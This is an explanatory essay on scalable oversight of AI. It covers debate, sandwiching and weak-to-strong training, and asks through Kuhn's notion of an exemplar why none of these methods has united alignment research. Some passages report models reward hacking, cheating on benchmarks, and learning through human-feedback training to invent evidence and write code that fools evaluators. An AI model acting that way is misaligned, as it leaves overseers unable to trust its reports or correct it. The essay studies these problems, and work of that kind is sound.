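# Why scalable oversight demonstrations have not consolidated alignment research

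## The problem of supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors

Scalable oversight is a part of AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor (a person or a smaller model) accurately judge or train a more capable AI system. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives a typical case, in which a developer trains a language model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and answer yes or no, for each law, whether the company broke it. Someone then has to check the answers, but rereading all the records would take the labour that the model was supposed to save.

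The term "scalable oversight" once had a narrower meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to make a limited amount of human supervision sufficient. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. The first problem can occur without the second, because a supervisor can lack time for a task she fully understands. Recent work such as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mostly follows the later definition.

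### How models learn from judgments

A developer first trains a language model to continue text, most of it from the web. All training after that is called post-training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in its title as the tool most associated with rapid progress in post-training. The method has three steps. First, an annotator reads a question with two answers from the model and picks the better one. Second, another model, called the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any answer. Third, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

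*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a formula called the Bradley-Terry model usually links the annotator's picks to scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that the annotator can recognise it.

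An AI can do some of the judging. In Constitutional AI, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites as an example, a model gives feedback based on written principles. This saves some human labour, but the AI judge may also accept an answer that is convincing but wrong. Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the result. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) credits many of the recent gains in AI reasoning to training on such verifiable rewards. Automatic checks are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The newest models do this less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2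 4.1%. But such a benchmark can count only the cheating that its makers can recognise.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what the human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and the system can learn by imitating them. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result, and human feedback works well there. On the hardest tasks, people cannot tell whether an answer is right even after someone explains it, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too complicated. Human feedback then rewards whatever the judge finds persuasive.

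*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fairly ordinary training procedure can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. The paper distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves of it, and what score the training process gives it. Training raises the score directly, and the developer hopes that correctness and approval follow. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a 5,000-word passage, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence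 for its answers on the reading task, and to write faulty code that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to try on the programming task.

Three minutes is a harsh limit for a passage of that length, and the models were small even for 2024, so the size of the effect tells us little about a careful reviewer working with a current model. The direction of the effect seems more robust, since nothing in the procedure favours a correct answer over a wrong one that the evaluator would accept just as readily. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human feedback, now states the general worry more strongly. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and penalties sometimes teach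 them to cheat more cleverly.

### The missing answer key

To score an oversight method, the experimenter needs to know the right answers, but nobody has them in the case that matters, when a system has surpassed all its supervisors. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that this follows from the definition: the tasks that call for scalable oversight are the ones humans struggle to evaluate, so humans will also struggle to verify that an oversight method has worked. Bowman and colleagues (2022) noted another obstacle, that no system yet exceeded human abilities broadly enough to practise on.

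Researchers get around this with a substitute case, a task on which the experimenter has the answer key and the supervisor does not. The supervisor works as though no key existed. The experimenter brings it out afterwards, to grade the result. There are several ways to put the supervisor at a disadvantage: recruit people without the relevant training, withhold a text they would need, give them too little time, or use a small model in their place. (How much success on such a task tells us about a task with no key at all is disputed.)

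Even the experimenter has to use the true labels carefully, because repeatedly checking methods against them may lead to choosing methods that happen to suit those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that they compared their results with the true labels many times while improving their methods. As a safeguard, they set aside their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

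### Three designs

Cotra (2021) proposed the first design, sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group supervises the model, and the more capable group supplies the answer key. In one of her examples, people fluent in both English and French first train a model to translate. People who know only one of the languages, and perhaps own a dictionary, then try to get equally good translations from a model by some process of their own. The central rule, as Bowman and colleagues state it, is that the non-experts may use no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts return only at the end of a cycle to evaluate the outcome. Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own first experiment. Participants could chat with a finished model but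 not retrain it, and the labels of existing question sets replaced the experts. Cotra recognized that the design no longer works once a model is better than every human at a task, such as picking stocks, because no group can then supply the answer key.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, the supervisor is a judge and the stronger system is a pair of AI debaters. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. Many of the later experiments use reading comprehension. The debaters can read and quote from a story, while the judge, a person or a weaker model, sees only the quotations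 and the arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used people as debaters as well as judges. The answer key comes from the question set, whose makers had people read the whole story without a time limit. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a less able model.

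Weak-to-strong generalization, the design of Burns and colleagues, needs no human participants. A small model stands in for the supervisor and a large one for the stronger system, and the experimenter uses an existing dataset with true labels. She trains the small model on some of those labels, has it label fresh examples, and then trains the large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. If the large model ends up more accurate than the small one, it has generalized from weak to strong. This could happen because a large model may already have learned from its original training text what the task requires, in which case the labels only need to point it to the right task. Hase, in the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, contrasts this with debate and sandwiching, which try to improve our ability to evaluate. Weak-to-strong training leaves the evaluation poor, in the hope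 that the model will generalize correctly anyway. Burns and colleagues likewise reserved the name "scalable oversight" for work that improves evaluation, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats weak-to-strong training as a proxy for scalable oversight, and the broader usage is convenient when comparing all three designs.

### One question under four protocols

A debate result means little unless we know how well the judge could have done without the debate. Suppose a judge is asked why a ferry captain in a short story turned back halfway across a strait. The judge has not read the story and must choose between two answers, that she saw smoke over the harbour (the correct answer) or that she was low on fuel.

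In direct answering, the judge picks an option without help from a stronger system. The judge can't see the story, so this is close to guessing. Kenton and colleagues also tested the same judge with access to the whole story, which shows how well it does with full information.

In assigned consultancy, a single adviser has read the story, and the experimenter tells it to defend smoke half the time and fuel the other half. The adviser quotes passages and answers the judge's questions, and then the judge decides. Open consultancy is the same except that the adviser chooses which answer to defend, normally the one it believes.

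Under debate, one adviser argues for smoke and another for fuel. The second might quote a line in which the captain glances at the fuel gauge. The first can reply with the next line, where she finds the tank half full. A lone consultant arguing for fuel would have left that line out, and a judge who had not read the story would have had little reason to ask for it. Kenton and colleagues also tried open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it chooses and the other must argue against it.

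Assigned and open consultancy set very different baselines. Suppose an adviser would choose the right answer to 90 questions out of 100 if left to itself, and a judge believes everything it says. The judge scores 50% under assigned consultancy and 90% under open consultancy, so a method that raises judges' accuracy to 80% beats the first baseline but falls short of the second. Kenton and colleagues use assigned consultancy to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Open consultancy is closer to how people consult a model in practice, but it can hide a failure, because the judge who scores 90% has caught none of the ten mistakes that oversight was meant to catch.

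Irving and colleagues offer a mathematical model for the hope that a short debate could settle a large question. In their example, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and Bob says that she is lying. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is also false, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and the process repeats until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test without counting the primes himself. More generally, the judge is an algorithm limited to polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Such a judge can settle the class of problems called NP by checking a single answer with no opponent. With two perfect debaters, he can settle PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is believed to be much larger. Irving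 and colleagues call this only an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and trained models do not play perfectly.

### Measuring the gap

Burns and colleagues report their results as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the accuracy of the weak supervisor on its own. The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on the true labels. Say the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 75% after learning from the supervisor's labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, so the method has recovered three quarters of the gap. The score is 0 if the strong model only matches the supervisor and negative if it does worse. Because PGR is a ratio, it does not show how wide the gap was. With a baseline of 76%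 and a ceiling of 80%, a gain of three points also gives 0.75. Computing PGR also requires the true labels, both to train the ceiling model and to grade all three results.

These designs give researchers a definite task and a way to grade the outcome, which is unusual in alignment. Anthropic says that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat as weak-to-strong training. The designs are also fairly easy to adopt. Burns and colleagues note that theirs works with any pairing of a weak model and a strong one, and Bowman and colleagues presented sandwiching as the basis of a research agenda for others to pursue. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used "exemplar" to mean a concrete solved problem that a research community accepts as the model for solving others. Why has no demonstration of scalable oversight become an exemplar for alignment research as a whole?

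## What Kuhn meant by an exemplar and how to recognise one

Kuhn (1962) set out to explain in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* why physicists and chemists seldom argue about the foundations of their subjects while psychologists and sociologists often do. Kuhn, who had trained as a physicist, began a year among social scientists in 1958 and was surprised by their open disagreements about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions. He concluded that they instead had past achievements that they all accepted and that gave them model problems and solutions, and he called these achievements paradigms.

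### Two senses of "paradigm"

The word "paradigm" soon caused confusion, because Kuhn had also used it for much larger things. In a Postscript of 1969 he separated two meanings. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that the members of a scientific community share, including their laws, their picture of what the world contains, their standards for a good theory and their worked examples. He proposed calling this a "disciplinary matrix". In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one of the worked examples, which he called an "exemplar". Students meet exemplars in laboratories, examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, and researchers meet more in journals. Every physicist, for instance, learns the inclined plane and the conical pendulum.

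Kuhn considered the narrow sense the deeper one, because people can know a general law without knowing how to use it. Newton's second law is f = ma. For a falling stone this becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), and for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). A student can understand a textbook chapter perfectly and still be unable to do the problems at the end of it. She can usually solve a new problem once she sees that it is like one she has already solved. Similarly, alignment researchers could all accept one definition of scalable oversight and still have no exemplar, since they would not know from the definition how to approach a new case.

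Scientists also adapt an exemplar to new problems rather than simply copying it. A Latin pupil who knows *amo, amas, amat* can produce *laudo, laudas, laudat* by changing the verb. But Kuhn compared a scientific paradigm to a judge's decision in the common law, which later judges apply to circumstances the first never considered.

### From a rolling ball to a water tank

Kuhn's best illustration uses three problems in mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its starting height on a second slope of any steepness. He learned to see this as the same situation as a pendulum with all its weight at one point. In modern notation, a body moving at speed v can rise by v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

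The weight of a real pendulum is spread out, and the parts farther from the pivot move faster. Christiaan Huygens wanted to find the pendulum with all its weight at one point that would swing with the same period. He imagined the real pendulum breaking apart mid-swing into many small bobs, each rising as high as its speed allowed. He reasoned that their common centre of gravity would rise as far as it had fallen.

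For example, suppose a weightless rod carries two equal weights, 1 metre and 2 metres from the pivot. When a point 1 metre along the rod has dropped by c metres, the centre of gravity has dropped by 1.5c. If the rod is turning at ω radians per second, the weights move at ω and 2ω metres per second. Once freed from the rod, they would rise by ω²/2g and 4ω²/2g, which averages 5ω²/4g. Setting this equal to 1.5c gives ω² = 1.2gc. For a point-weight pendulum of length L, the same reasoning gives ω² = 2gc/L. The two swing together if L = 2/1.2, or about 1.67 metres.

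Daniel Bernoulli then used Huygens's pendulum to find how fast water runs out of a hole in a tank. In a brief moment the centre of gravity of the water falls slightly, as though a thin layer had moved from the surface down to the hole. Bernoulli imagined each particle of water flying upward as high as its speed allowed, which would bring the centre of gravity back to its old height. In a wide tank only the water in the jet moves noticeably, so the height it would rise, v²/2g, equals the depth of the hole, h, and v = √(2gh). For a hole 1 metre down, that is about 4.4 metres per second.

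All three problems use one law, which people at the time stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn pointed out that these words would have been almost useless to someone who did not know the problems. Huygens and Bernoulli had to learn from earlier solutions what could count as a descent or ascent. Bernoulli would not have solved the water tank problem by repeating the pendulum experiment with a different pendulum.

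### What makes a problem a puzzle

According to Kuhn, most scientists spend their careers extending an accepted achievement to new cases or making it more precise. He called this work normal science and its problems puzzles. Researchers can take for granted that a puzzle has a solution, and that only their own lack of ingenuity stands in the way. A problem's importance does not affect whether it is a puzzle. Kuhn thought that the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, largely because they may have no solution. He compared them to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes.

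A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as solving it. A child could scatter jigsaw pieces on the floor and make a more original picture than the one on the box, but she would not have solved the jigsaw. Kuhn's scientific example is the moon's orbit, which physicists tried for decades to derive from Newton's laws without success. Some suggested changing the law of gravity at short distances, which would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. Physicists as a group kept the law, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply it successfully. If they had been free to adjust the law to fit the orbit, anyone could have claimed a solution, and they would have had no way to tell whether the original problem was solved.

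### How the electricians came to agree

In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group regarded attraction and the generation of electricity by friction as the basic phenomena, and explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound. Another thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. Both groups had difficulty explaining conduction. A third group started from conduction and treated electricity as a fluid, but could not easily explain attraction and repulsion. Most of these experimenters read each other's work, but Kuhn found that they kept going back over fundamentals because they had no common body of belief to build on.

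The fluid theory gave several of its supporters the idea of bottling electricity. In the mid-1740s, at least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin tried to explain the jar almost from the start of his research, and Kuhn considers his success in doing so the most effective argument for Franklin's theory. The theory was far from complete, and never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

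The electricians then moved on to narrower questions and built special equipment to answer them. Earlier attempts to measure electrical force with pan balances had found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb succeeded with an apparatus that measured the force between point charges. Its design depended on the idea that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Electricians never agreed completely. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electric fluids instead of one, and electricians disagreed about this for many years, but they soon decided that no experiment could settle it and continued their work. A few people never converted. Franklin wrote that his rival Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect except for one pupil.

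Kuhn says an achievement that can found a research tradition is unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of supporters away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them all sorts of problems to solve. At first its success is mostly a promise, based on a few incomplete examples, so it would be unfair to reject a demonstration of scalable oversight because it works on only a few tasks.

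### Four tests

Kuhn offers no checklist for spotting an exemplar, but his account suggests four tests:

1. Researchers from rival schools recognise the result as a success on a problem they consider pressing.
2. Other researchers use it as a model for solving new problems.
3. The community agrees on what counts as a solution.
4. The result leaves further puzzles that a competent researcher can expect to solve.

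According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them and sets the standard for judging the solutions. A result comes to have these functions for a whole field instead of one school because rivals recognise it.

Each test is easy to pass in a weak form. Praise from a result's own school is weak evidence of what rivals think of it. Running a debate experiment on another set of reading questions repeats a known pattern, like conjugating another Latin verb. It would be more impressive to solve an unfamiliar problem, such as checking a year of automated research, by seeing how it resembles an earlier debate. As for agreed rules, the same debate result can beat assigned consultancy and fall short of open consultancy, so researchers who disagree about the baseline cannot agree on whether the debate worked. Almost any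 experiment, including a failed one, leaves open questions, so the fourth test counts only questions that people have good reason to think they can answer.

Whether a result counts as an exemplar also depends on the size of the community being considered. Kuhn thought that a typical scientific community might have about a hundred members, and that a revolution could take place in one of fewer than twenty-five. A result could therefore be an exemplar for people who study debate but mean little to other alignment researchers.

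### What "preparadigmatic" means in alignment

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, usually meaning that its research programmes disagree about fundamentals, such as what would make an advanced AI dangerous or what counts as progress. The word also hints that these disagreements will one day clear up, as they did in the early study of electricity.

By the time he wrote the Postscript, Kuhn had come to think that the competing schools of an immature field have paradigms too, which makes the term "preparadigmatic" slightly awkward. A mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to solving them and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. So a following for debate or weak-to-strong training does not show that alignment has left its preparadigmatic period.

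Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks many of his colleagues misread the term. In his view, a paradigm forms when someone produces a result that people with other approaches also find impressive. He therefore thinks researchers should find out which problems others consider important and attack those problems with their own methods. He rejects the common advice that researchers in a preparadigmatic field should put a lot of effort into explaining their assumptions and agendas to each other so that ideas spread and eventually create a paradigm. He doesn't think paradigms form by ideas spreading until everyone settles on some weighted average of them.

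Kuhn's text supports Kwa. Kuhn wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving, better than their competitors do, a few problems that practitioners recognise as acute. But explanation matters more than Kwa allows. Kuhn thought that few established researchers would be persuaded by another school without some effort to translate each side's claims into the other's terms. Concrete results that both sides can describe in the same words may still be what makes that effort seem worthwhile.

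Kwa names five researchers to represent different clusters within the field: Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau. The sample is rough but useful for testing whether rivals recognise an exemplar. Christiano co-wrote the debate proposal and Leike co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, so we would learn little from their approval of their own designs. We would learn more from the approval of Soares, who has long worked on the theory of ideal agents, or Bau, who studies how neural networks work internally.

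### Objections to using Kuhn here

Early critics complained that nobody could tell what a paradigm was. In *The Nature of a Paradigm*, Margaret Masterman counted at least twenty-one senses of the word in Kuhn's book, from a myth to a piece of laboratory equipment. Lakatos and Musgrave printed her essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), with a reply in which Kuhn admitted that his treatment had been "badly confused". Masterman, a sympathetic critic, sorted the senses into three groups (world-views, shared habits and achievements, and concrete tools) and argued that the tools came first, because nobody can solve a puzzle with a world-view. She wrote that a new science starts from some trick that works and the insight that it applies to the field. This is close to the idea of an exemplar, and using "paradigm" only in that sense avoids most of the confusion.

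Her other criticism is a stronger objection to the word "preparadigmatic". Masterman thought Kuhn had failed to distinguish fields with no paradigm from fields with too many. She put the psychology, social science and information science of her day in the second group. Each technique in these fields defined a small area in which people solved puzzles and made progress. But each area was narrower than the subject people wanted to understand, the techniques defined that subject in conflicting ways, and the field as a whole made no long-term progress. Having too many paradigms seems to describe alignment at least as well as having none. The question would then be why the field's local exemplars do not spread or merge, rather than why it has no exemplar. The four tests can distinguish a local exemplar from none at all, because a local one would do well on reuse, agreed rules and solvable puzzles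 within its own school but fail to win over rivals.

Masterman also warned that normal science can set in prematurely, when researchers follow a fashion and imitate one another without checking that the technique suits the field. She thought the risk was greatest where computers could give a false impression of scientific efficiency. A growing number of experiments on one design is therefore weak evidence that the design is good.

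Others doubt whether Kuhn's theory is true. Its support comes mainly from case studies in the physical sciences that he picked himself, and a sceptic can fairly ask for a study that defines "paradigm" and "normal science" well enough to count them, then tests the theory against science since the 1960s. In the reply that Lakatos and Musgrave printed, Kuhn defended his method by arguing that the theory made sense of behaviour by great scientists that older views had treated as aberrant. He granted that this was circular but denied that it was viciously so. His defence falls well short of the test the sceptic wants. But the truth of his theory matters little here, because whether alignment researchers share a template is a factual question about them, and they could lack one even if Kuhn were wrong about how the electricians acquired theirs. His theory would matter more for a prediction that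 alignment must find an exemplar or stagnate, for which there is little evidence.

A further objection is that alignment may not need a shared exemplar, because it aims to build something. Its researchers largely agree that they want AI that is good for people and argue about how to get it, whereas schools in physics can disagree about what an explanation even is. Kuhn treated medicine, technology and law as partial exceptions because they exist to meet a need from outside. He added that engineers and many doctors, unlike scientists, have to choose problems for their urgency, whether or not they have the tools to solve them. If alignment is like engineering, it might make do with several partial methods. I would not press the comparison far, since engineers can usually test a bridge or an engine and agree on whether it works.

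It is hard to tell early on whether a piece of work will become an exemplar. Kuhn placed the electricians' change somewhere between 1740 and 1780, and Masterman admitted that only hindsight can distinguish a new science from a new line of research. The debate proposal dates from 2018 and the weak-to-strong paper from 2023, so the fact that they have not united the field by 2026 is only weak evidence that they never will.

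### Puzzles about a system that does not exist

Nobody can guarantee that there is a way to supervise an AI that surpasses people at almost everything, and no such system exists to test a method on. Like a cure for cancer, which Kuhn used as an example, this problem may be urgent and even solvable, but it does not yet meet his definition of a puzzle.

The tasks that researchers substitute for it come closer. They have answer keys, so an experimenter can tell whether a method succeeded. It is less clear that success is possible. In weak-to-strong training, the ceiling shows how accurate the strong model can be, but not that any method can reach that accuracy using only a weak model's labels. But Kuhn did not require proof that a problem can be solved. A community assumes that its problems have solutions because it trusts the achievement they are modelled on, and a run of successes on substitute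 tasks could earn the same trust.

The connection between the substitute and the real problem is harder to establish. Kuhn describes a physicist who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light. The physicist has to show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers the instrument attaches to the lines of a spectrum are wavelengths. If he fails, his colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing. Similarly, the peaks in electron scattering that physicists now read as a sign of electron waves had no apparent significance when first observed. They became a measurement only after a theory had predicted that matter would behave like a wave and physicists had redesigned the apparatus to match.

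A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75 on some dataset is in a similar position. Treating it as a measure of how well people could supervise a superhuman system would require a theory of which features carry over from one case to the other. Alignment researchers have not agreed on such a theory. Some expect methods that work on today's models to work on much stronger ones, some think success today is no evidence about stronger models, and most hold views in between.

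Researchers can legitimately work with an imaginary case. Huygens imagined a pendulum coming apart in mid-swing, but he could check his answer by timing a real one. Oversight researchers can do something similar on a small scale by using experiments on weaker models to predict how a method will perform on the next, stronger generation, and then testing it. If such predictions kept proving correct, researchers would have grounds for treating the substitute tasks as puzzles about the real problem. Even then, the check would work only as long as someone knew the correct answers to the tasks.

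## Sandwiching: non-experts working with a model

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, by Cotra, starts with the example of health advice. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on far more medical text than most people ever read, and it seemed capable of giving better advice than strangers on Reddit. But by default, it continued a health question the way a random internet user might. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice and tell that they had succeeded. She hoped that practice on cases like this would prepare researchers to supervise systems more capable than any human.

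### The proposal

A sandwiching project starts with a "fuzzy" task, one that nobody can write a program to score, such as giving advice or writing stories. Go isn't fuzzy, because its rules settle who won and a model can learn from wins and losses without human judgment. The researcher then looks for a model whose ability at the task falls between that of the non-experts and the experts. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a coding model with demonstrations and feedback until it solves simple puzzles well. People who can't code then try to match that standard using a process they can carry out themselves.

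Cotra expected a successful process to combine several kinds of help. Other models could explain technical terms to the non-experts or find and summarise relevant papers, and the model itself could explain its work in simpler terms. The researchers could split a problem among many people, train them, and learn to separate good judgments from mistakes. The process was not supposed to depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject. If it worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability, Cotra saw no particular reason why it should fail once a model went from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

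One commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* thought there was already plenty of evidence on such problems, most of it discouraging. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what she wants but not the law, while her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. The commenter expected that an owner with legal training would get a much better contract, and thought centuries of practice had not closed the gap. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies Cotra's roles to a similar problem, in which someone who knows little about programming asks a model to build software. The user can neither state exactly what she wants nor reliably check the result. The aim is for the model to produce a requirements document that fits her wishes almost as well as one produced under an expert's supervision. The first sandwiching experiment did not test this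 difficulty because it used exam questions, whose right answers do not depend on what anyone wants.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, consists largely of practice questions for exams, from high-school to professional level, and many need specialised knowledge. The second, QuALITY, asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes to answer, so they could not read all of it.

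Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five people for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with a model's help and a different 100 without it. The screen showed the question next to a chat window for a 52-billion-parameter assistant. The assistant did not receive the exam questions automatically, so participants had to decide what to ask it. They could reset the conversation, which cleared the assistant's memory but left the earlier text on the screen. After choosing an answer, they rated their confidence and then saw the correct answer.

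One person in each group did far better alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), and Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results. Excluding them seems reasonable, because someone who outperforms the model cannot stand in for a non-expert. But it also makes cases in which the model fails to help harder to observe, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. The human scores therefore come from only four participants per question set.

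| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

No experts took part. The 90% for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit.

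The pairs beat the model's best score by about ten points on both question sets, and beat people working alone by 18 and 28 points. Bowman and colleagues called this encouraging, but they described chatting with a model as a "trivial baseline" and hoped that others would test methods such as debate. Their main claim was that researchers could run useful sandwiching experiments with existing models and question sets.

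They also gave reasons not to rely on this method to oversee more capable systems. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which real supervisors could not do. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect already practised the task. Participants were also sometimes confidently wrong because they accepted plausible claims they could not check. When the four people's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

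Cotra's standard was to match the experts, and the pairs fell short of the expert estimate by about 15 points on MMLU and about 17 on QuALITY. They did beat both the person and the model working alone, but that standard is easier to meet, and a pair can meet it without any oversight taking place.

### How a pair can win without checking anything

A person working with a model can score higher than either would alone without checking any of the model's answers. She answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers to the rest. A quiz team benefits in the same way when one member answers the questions on sport and another answers those on opera, with neither checking the other's answers.

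A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could have worked for Bowman's participants. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Her score is k + (1 − k)/4, which equals 57.2%, the score of people alone on MMLU, if k is about 0.43. If she instead accepts the model's answers to the other 57% of the questions, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The actual pairs scored 75.4%. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives about 72%, and the actual pairs scored 76.8%.

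The close match on MMLU is partly luck. The model probably does worse than usual on questions that people find hard, which would lower the prediction. Participants could also improve its answers by asking for step-by-step reasoning, which would raise the prediction. But the calculation shows that the pairs could have reached their MMLU score without catching any of the model's mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked for signs of this strategy in Bowman's data. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second dataset from Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gains may be explained by participants answering what they knew and deferring to the model otherwise. The evidence is indirect, since hard questions would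 lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers even if cross-examining the model helped.

Bowman and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where I would expect participants to do more real checking. QuALITY participants told them that they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. On MMLU, participants had no text to consult and could only compare the model's claims with each other and with what they already knew.

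Researchers at Google DeepMind have since produced a clear case of people and an AI doing better together than either did alone, without the people supervising the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Both could search the web. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often its usable verdicts agreed. When agreement was 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of people who had never seen it.

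People's votes replaced the AI's answers on the 280 sentences where it was least sure. The AI had been right on 60.5% of these and the votes were right on 71.3%, so accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%. The combination was more accurate than either the AI or the people alone, but the people had answered in the AI's place rather than supervised it.

The extra accuracy is useful to a developer who wants accurate labels, wherever it comes from. But the gain exists only while people get some questions right that the AI gets wrong, and it may shrink as AI systems learn more. Looking separately at the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong shows more about whether a person is supervising. A good supervisor rejects many of the wrong answers without rejecting too many of the right ones.

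### When the non-experts know very little

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with questions that participants would know little about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right about exactly three of the four. They also taught participants the techniques that had seemed to help in Bowman's experiment, such as resetting the chat and asking about each option separately. Participants got 55% right on their own, only slightly better than chance, and 71% after talking to the model. If they had copied the model's direct answers, they would have got 75%.

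Participants did catch some mistakes. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them finished with the right answer to it. In 20 of these cases, the model happened to support the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways. However, the overall score of 71% implies that participants also finished without the right answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. Some of them did supervise the model, then, but as a group they lost more right answers through false alarms than they gained by catching mistakes.

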